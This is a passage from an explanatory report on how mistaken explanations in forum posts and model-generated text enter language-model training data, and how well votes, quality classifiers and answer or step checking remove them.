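The first term is the fresh supply of correct text, and the second is an imperfect copy of the old supply. Le used an equation of this kind for the city experiment, measuring its parameters in a world where nobody moved and then using it to predict accuracy in the changing worlds. The average error was 2.3 percentage points for moderately common facts and 0.9 points for rare ones. The predictions failed for the most common facts and for models that kept their predecessors' weights.

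The toy model leaves out several things that could change the result a great deal, most importantly that models can correct errors as well as repeat them. If models corrected half of the errors in their training text, the final error rate at a 90 percent share would be 9.2 percent, slightly below the human rate. Current models solve many problems that forum users get wrong, so the error rate may not rise steadily in subjects where models are strong.

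The equation also treats all errors alike, but models learn coherent errors more readily than random ones, so coherent errors can spread faster than it predicts. Seven of the ten forum threads about the course problem give 12 as the answer. A model that always writes its most probable answer would give 12 every time. If that model wrote half of the next corpus, the share of explanations that reach 12 would rise from 70 to 85 percent.

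Finally, the toy model assumes that the amount of human writing stays constant, but it may fall as people turn to language models for answers. In a theoretical model by Le, more and more people stop finding things out for themselves, until asking a language model is no better than doing the work. If finding out takes everyone the same effort, people end up no better off than they were without the language model. Nobody has tested this with real users.

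Evidence so far on whether people are leaving forums is mixed. Ibrahim and Zaki ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in posts to Reddit's advice communities, relative to hobby communities, in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. An earlier study they cite found a 25 percent fall in activity on Stack Overflow.

### What checking can remove

Checking can keep errors low even when models write most of the text. Suppose a checker in the toy model removes half of the wrong machine-written explanations before training, and developers generate more text to replace them. When models write 90 percent of the text, this lowers the final error rate from 37.9 to 6.2 percent.

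The benefit of checking depends on which errors the checker can find. Le cites research by Yi and colleagues (2026) in which checking could raise a model only to the checker's level. Grading by final answers, for example, would remove the double-counting solution to the course problem but keep the one that reached the right answer by luck, and forum questions usually have no answer key to grade against.

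Selecting text that looks normal is a poor way to filter model output. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. A model is also likely to assign a high probability to a popular mistake that appeared often in its training data.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

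Developers who generate training text themselves can choose its source, its share of the corpus and the checks it must pass. One common method is *rephrasing*, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in a different style. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite passages from C4, a cleaned web corpus, in several styles, such as questions and answers. They then pretrained models on different mixtures and averaged their scores on seven tests:

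| Pretraining text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 57.6% |
| C4 rewritten as questions and answers | 55.7% |
| Equal parts of both | 59.3% |

Rewritten English text worked best when added to the original. The benefit also depended on the source's quality. Adding rewritten text to FineWeb-Edu, which developers had already filtered for educational value, slightly lowered the score. With lower-quality German, Spanish and Italian pages, even rewritten text alone raised scores by more than three points.

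Some developers now replace web text entirely with model-generated text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of it is questions with reasoning traces and answers based on passages from the articles. About 20 percent of these questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that models trained on the corpus don't learn to answer everything with confidence.

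A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH outscored two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia text and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended tests. The other two models received brief fine-tuning to learn the answer formats, but SYNTH provided far more practice at answering questions, which could account for part of the gap. Removing the traces from SYNTH left multiple-choice scores about the same but lowered the open-ended average from 24.3 to 22.0 percent.

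The SYNTH model was also fairly accurate about subjects in its training data. When it was asked about 500 people, places and other topics from the source articles, Wikipedia supported 42 percent of its statements and contradicted 11 percent. The articles did not contain enough information to judge the rest. Of the statements that could be judged, 79 percent were right, compared with 66 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size.

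This accuracy depended on whether the source articles covered the topic. For a larger SYNTH model, 82 percent of checkable statements were correct on topics in the articles, compared with 62 percent on other topics. The model also declined to answer 67 percent of the time on topics outside the articles, compared with 20 percent on topics in them.

These figures describe the trained models, not the text they learned from. An error in a model's answer could come from a false sentence in SYNTH or from imperfect learning of a true one. Pieler and colleagues measured only test scores, and there seems to be no published count of the factual errors that rephrasing adds to a large corpus. So it is unclear whether rephrased corpora improve models because they contain few errors or because their clear format outweighs the errors.

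Basing text on a source also doesn't correct the source's mistakes. SYNTH's developers generated about 100 questions from each passage, which helps a model memorise the facts in it but would also repeat any error. Doing the same with a forum post about the course problem could produce a hundred polished versions of the double-counting method, most of which would probably survive deduplication.

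## Do votes and quality filters remove mistaken explanations?

Votes and quality filters remove some mistaken explanations but leave many in place, and the errors that remain may be the most convincing. A vote shows that a reader liked an answer, and common automatic filters score how educational or well explained a page looks, but neither measures whether the text is correct. Most of the evidence compares votes or scores with the texts themselves. Researchers who trained models on filtered text measured general ability, not whether the models repeated mistakes from the data.

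### How developers use votes

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the pretraining text for GPT-2. It collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). People may upvote a link because the page is informative or just because it is funny.

For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI applied a stricter rule to the answers themselves. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, started with a September 2024 copy of the Stack Exchange forums and kept only questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker had marked as the most helpful. They then dropped every question-answer pair in which the question had fewer than 3 votes or the answer had fewer than 5.

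This left 2.48 million documents with 1.26 billion tokens, which the team used in mid-training. These documents made up only about 2.5 percent of the smallest mix, but the team repeated them twice in a larger mix and four times in the largest. Each document joins a question to its answer but leaves out the comments below the answer, where readers on these sites often point out mistakes.

Developers can also use votes to train a *preference model*, which scores answers and can then supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, built training pairs from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. In each pair, the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. The loss for a pair is

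$$L = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - [f(a^+) - f(a^-)]\big), \qquad \lambda = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes}(a^+)}{\text{votes}(a^-)}$$

where *f* is the model's score, *a*⁺ is the more popular answer and *a*⁻ the less popular one. The loss reaches zero once the popular answer leads by at least λ. Suppose the double-counting reply to the course problem has 20 upvotes and the correct reply has 10. Then λ is 0.3, and training pushes the model to score the wrong reply at least 0.3 higher.

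Votes influence training data less directly through the DCLM filter. According to *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the filter's examples of good text were high-scoring posts from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and sample responses to instructions. The filter favours pages that resemble these examples, so votes on one forum affect which pages from across the web enter a corpus.

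### What a threshold can achieve

Suppose 20 percent of a forum's answers are wrong, and a vote threshold passes 40 percent of the wrong answers and 60 percent of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 8 wrong and 48 right ones pass, so 14.3 percent of what remains is wrong. The filter cuts the error rate by less than a third and discards 32 right answers.

In general, if *w* is the share of wrong answers before filtering, and *p*_w and *p*_r are the rates at which wrong and right answers pass, then

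$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{p_w}{p_r}$$

where *w*′ is the share of wrong answers afterwards. Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. A threshold that passes 4 percent of wrong answers and 6 percent of right ones looks far stricter, but it leaves exactly the same error rate and a tenth of the data. Raising a threshold helps only if wrong answers become rarer among the more popular ones.

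### Votes compared with expert judgement

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) checked 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code. They labelled an answer insecure if any of its code broke a rule on a fixed list, such as a ban on certain outdated ciphers. By this standard, 45 percent were insecure.

Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones, so keeping only accepted answers would have lowered the insecure share only slightly, from 45.1 to 44.6 percent. Votes didn't reliably separate secure answers from insecure ones either. Insecure answers had a higher average score (14, compared with 5), but a test that compares ranks found no significant difference, so a few very popular posts probably explain the gap. Even among answers by users with at least 20,000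 reputation points, which people earn mainly through upvotes, 34 percent were insecure.

The most common problem was in code for encrypted connections, where 70 percent of the answers were insecure. A typical asker cannot connect to a server because their program rejects the server's certificate, the file that proves its identity. The popular fix makes the program accept any certificate. The error message disappears, so the asker sees that the answer works, but the program no longer checks the server's identity.

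Other answers became bad advice only after people had voted for them. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5, a method of scrambling data whose weaknesses became widely known later. In 2011, the asker in another thread accepted an answer that recommended an insecure cipher. Commenters pointed out the problem, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013.

Fischer and colleagues grouped nearly identical pieces of code and found that insecure groups were slightly larger than secure ones, averaging 3.8 copies compared with 3.0, so repetition didn't indicate quality either. The largest insecure group had 32 copies. Askers had accepted 13 of the answers containing this code, and 25 of the answers had no warning in their text or comments. Deduplicating whole documents could easily leave all 32 copies in a corpus because they appear in different posts.

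This is a hard case for voters, and the study included only code that appeared in at least two similar versions. Votes did better in a less technical test. In *User ratings as a predictor of linguistic feedback quality*, Torsani (2019) studied about 600 replies on the Italian Yahoo! Answers to people who wanted short foreign-language sentences corrected. Two expert teachers rated each reply, and their ratings correlated only weakly with users' votes, but replies that users rated positively were generally correct. Votes may therefore be good enough for choosing acceptable answers even when they are poor at ranking them.

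The evidence on medical advice is less reassuring. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, three dermatologists examined 300 requests for skin advice on Reddit and the top comment on each. In 31 percent of cases, the comment suggested a diagnosis that none of the three had made. Some of these comments may have been right, because the dermatologists were working from photographs and all three agreed only 52 percent of the time. The study did not check the less popular comments, which could have been worse.

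Some evidence suggests that Reddit users favor accurate posts. According to Tech Newsday's *Fact checked Reddit stories gets more upvotes* (2023), Robert Bond and Kelly Garrett found that political posts with news that fact-checkers rated true drew more positive reactions than posts with news rated false. These posts shared news, though, and did not explain how to solve a problem.

Together, the studies suggest that votes work best when ordinary readers can recognise a mistake. Many people can spot an ungrammatical sentence, but few will notice a security hole in a program that runs. The double-counting solution is more like the security hole.

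### What voters respond to

Voters also respond to things that have little to do with an answer's content. In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities and built a statistical model to predict which answer a person would choose. The best predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all the replies to the question. Word count itself had a slightly negative effect, so people seem to favour answers that fill more of the screen than their rivals, rather than long answers in general.

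Both habits grew stronger as a question attracted more answers. People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it, even though its text hadn't changed. A high score on an accepted answer is therefore not independent evidence of quality, which matters for rules like OLMo 2's that use both.

Even so, the correlation between score and acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. Askers relied on an answer's position and length even more than voters did, perhaps because they know less about the subject, and Burghardt and colleagues suggest that votes may be a better standard than acceptance. Their data cannot fully separate the effects of position and length from those of quality, since an answer may be at the top because it is good, and a longer answer may contain more useful information.

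Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove such influences from the votes. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. The answer's quality is *q*, *R* reflects how positive its earlier votes were, *L* is its relative length and *D* is its position on the page. The other Greek letters measure how much each influence matters, and the method estimates them from the order in which people voted.

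As an invented example, let β be 3 and ignore earlier votes and length. An answer with a *q* of 0 would get 82 percent positive votes in first place but 65 percent in fourth. A fourth-place answer that also gets 82 percent must have a *q* of 0.9. The method therefore gives more credit for positive votes earned low on the page.

The corrected rankings agreed better with GPT-4o's quality judgements than the sites' own rankings did, but Liu and colleagues did not compare them with expert judgements. The correction also cannot help if voters like an answer because they share its mistake. If most readers find double-counting natural, the wrong reply will get a high *q* wherever it appears on the page.

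Writing style also affects votes. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities, accounting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Each standard deviation increase in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40 percent, while tentative wording lowered them. The study covered the posts that open discussions, not the replies, and it did not measure accuracy. If replies follow the same pattern, a hedged claim will get fewer votes than the same claim made without a hedge.

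In some communities, people also reward answers for how they treat the asker. Hengyi Fu examined 875 answers to vaccine questions on Stack Exchange's medical site and found that acceptance was linked to citing data, but also to sharing personal experience and acknowledging the asker's concerns. The most popular reply sometimes doesn't answer the question. *A survey of Community Question Answering* (2017) notes that memes and sarcastic one-liners often collect many upvotes.

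Votes don't reliably screen out machine-written text either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human comments on Reddit with those of comments that their detector attributed to machines. Of their 102 comparisons, each within one community and one month, 76 showed no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the comments attributed to machines scored higher. However, seven of the 26 came from r/teenagers, where the detector may have been mistaken, and the comparisons did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity.

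A preference model trained on votes can pick up preferences that do not carry over to other text. Rosset and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of model-written answers to difficult research questions. After training on upvotes alone, it agreed with human judges 38.3 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94 percent of the time, but the preference model agreed with them in only 28 percent of these comparisons.

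This is partly because the style was unfamiliar to the model, which had learned only from human answers. Rosset and colleagues then added other kinds of training pairs, including some that compared a sound answer with a version containing believable false claims. Agreement rose to 66.8 percent, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4 percent. They did not use the preference model to train a language model, so their work does not show how vote-based rewards affect a chatbot's mistakes.

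Votes can also affect what a model uses after training. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that writes answers from Reddit discussions. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post. A correction is usually a reply to the mistaken comment rather than to the post, so the tool could quote the mistake and leave out the correction. The study did not measure how often this happens.

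### Why the most convincing errors may survive

A threshold can lower the overall error rate while making some errors more common. The earlier example assumed that 40 percent of wrong answers pass, but some kinds of wrong answer will pass more often than others. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, and the 200 wrong ones include 120 with an obvious fault and 80 that most readers find convincing:

| Kind of answer | Before | Pass rate | After | Share before | Share after |
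|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 60% | 480 | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Wrong, obvious fault | 120 | 20% | 24 | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong, convincing | 80 | 70% | 56 | 8.0% | 10.0% |

The overall error rate still falls from 20 to 14.3 percent, but convincing errors grow from 8 to 10 percent of the corpus and from 40 to 70 percent of all errors. Any kind of answer becomes more common if its pass rate is above the overall rate, which is 56 percent here. Convincing errors would therefore become slightly more common even if they passed at the same 60 percent rate as right answers.

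The pass rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a similar pattern in practice. Readers tend to rate explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones, and someone who would make the same mistake has no reason to downvote the explanation. In Fischer's data, insecure answers that seemed to work were accepted about as often as secure ones.

Models do not learn all errors equally well. In Krestnikov's experiments, models favoured correct solutions over random errors but generally not over coherent ones. Obvious slips are more likely to be random, while convincing mistakes are often misunderstandings that many people share. Votes may therefore remove mostly errors that a model would not have learned anyway. Nobody seems to have tested this by training models on the same forum's posts with and without vote filtering.

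### Filters that score style

Votes exist only on some sites, so developers use automatic classifiers for the rest of the web. To make the FineWeb-Edu filter, its developers had a large model score over 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3. When Walsh and colleagues applied this threshold to their web pages, only 5.8 percent passed.

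Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such scores depend on presentation. They took 100,000 random web pages and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep the information and change only the format. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and two similar classifiers from Nvidia:

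| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Because so few pages normally pass, even a few percent could make the rewritten pages a large part of a filtered corpus. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

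Part of the problem comes from the large model whose scores the classifiers copy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most and had three students rate each one by the same criteria. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's.

The rewritten pages may not have had the same content as the originals, since a model can introduce errors or leave things out. A clearer page can also be more educational, so a higher score is not always a mistake. The experiment shows that the classifiers are sensitive to style, but it does not measure whether they score correct explanations above mistaken ones. Testing this would require pages that differ only in whether the explanation is right, such as two equally tidy solutions to the course problem.

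These classifiers may not do well on such a test. They have 110 million parameters, far fewer than models that often miss errors in reasoning. They also process at most 512 tokens at a time, so the faulty step in a longer page may fall outside the part they score.

Some filters cannot detect a mistake even in principle. Gohari and colleagues use a readability formula that adds the number of words to the number of very short words (three characters or fewer) and divides by the number of sentences. Changing "the answer is 9" to "the answer is 12" leaves the score the same. They set different limits for different subjects because a single limit would remove many good science and medicine pages that are hard to read.

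### The case for filters

Developers can reply that they use these filters because they work. Gohari and colleagues cut FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, to about 10 trillion by combining the DCLM classifier with their readability formula, a second classifier, a filter for oddly formatted text and further deduplication. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.73 percentage points higher on 11 benchmarks when trained on 350 billion tokens from the new corpus than when trained on the same number from the original. On a wider set of 20, the gain was 1.75 points.

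Walsh and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when they filtered text for mid-training. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model each time and trained it on 50 billion tokens:

| Text for mid-training | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Best pages by the DCLM classifier | 73.5 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 24.5 |
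| The same, with a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 3 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 30.5 |
| The same, with a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 2 | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |

These figures understate what filtering can do, because the DCLM classifier had already filtered the web pages in the ordinary mix. The filtered mixes also contained much more program code and reference text, so the differences are not due to the filters alone. The last column is especially uncertain because it covers only 200 word problems. Adding mathematical text to the last mix raised its score on these problems from 28.5 to 52.0, far more than any change of filter did.

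A quality filter can improve a model's benchmark scores without removing mistaken explanations. Much of the text it removes is advertising, lists and other material that explains nothing, and training on less of this can improve a model considerably. A model can also learn a few mistakes without much effect on its average benchmark score.

A useful filter could increase the share of mistaken explanations in a corpus. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified, the DCLM filter raised the share of forums and comment sections from about 9 to 15 percent. If one in five of those pages contained a mistaken explanation both before and after filtering, such pages would grow from about 1.8 to 3 percent of the corpus. A model trained on the filtered corpus might still be better overall, since correct explanations would grow by the same proportion.

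### Checking answers, steps and sources

Filters that look for errors directly have a better chance of removing them. The simplest compares the final answer with a key. A stricter one checks the steps, which can mean checking only the arithmetic or also checking that each step fits the problem. The four solutions to the course problem show what each would catch:

| Solution | Answer | Final answer checked | Arithmetic checked | Fit to the problem checked |
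|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Double-counting | 12 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Slip | 15 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Lucky | 9 | Kept | Kept | Removed |

Checking answers against a key takes little effort and catches every wrong result, even those readers find convincing. But many forum questions, such as why a program crashes or how a vaccine works, have no single short answer to check.

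The measured benefit of checking answers varies with the task. In Chandra and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, checking helped a lot on number puzzles, less on competition mathematics and not at all on school word problems. Yu and colleagues found that it made little difference on average.

Checking each step could locate the faulty line in the solution with the slip, so that its method, which is worth learning, could be kept. A program can do this perfectly for artificial problems like those in iGSM, but a person or another model has to judge whether each step in a forum post follows. People are too slow to check a web corpus, and models often miss natural errors, as Wu and colleagues' small models did even after practice on planted ones. A model that double-counts would probably also approve a post that double-counts.

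Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy on competition mathematics was five points lower when a quarter of the training traces had faulty reasoning throughout. A perfect step checker would remove all of those traces, so the five-point drop gives a rough idea of its possible benefit. But those traces were much worse than typical forum mistakes, and an answer key would probably have caught most of them too.

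On ordinary web pages, the nearest equivalent is the technical-correctness label in Essential-Web, which, unlike a score for educational value, is meant to reflect whether the content is right. The label can help against convincing mistakes only if the classifier that assigns it can recognise them, and a classifier that learned from another model's judgements will tend to miss the same mistakes as that model.

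Developers could also keep doubtful text and label it with its source or reliability. Labels may help in training, as they seemed to when Xie and colleagues trained a student model to correct rationales labelled as wrong. Labels in a prompt are less dependable, since models moved towards a predictor's choice even when told in the prompt that the predictor was never right.

Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented arithmetic suggests that a label naming only the source is less useful if the source is right on some subjects and wrong on others. Real experts can be like this. One Stack Overflow user in Fischer's study was an Android expert with a reputation in the top 2 percent, and had posted nine insecure code snippets, apparently without knowing they were insecure.
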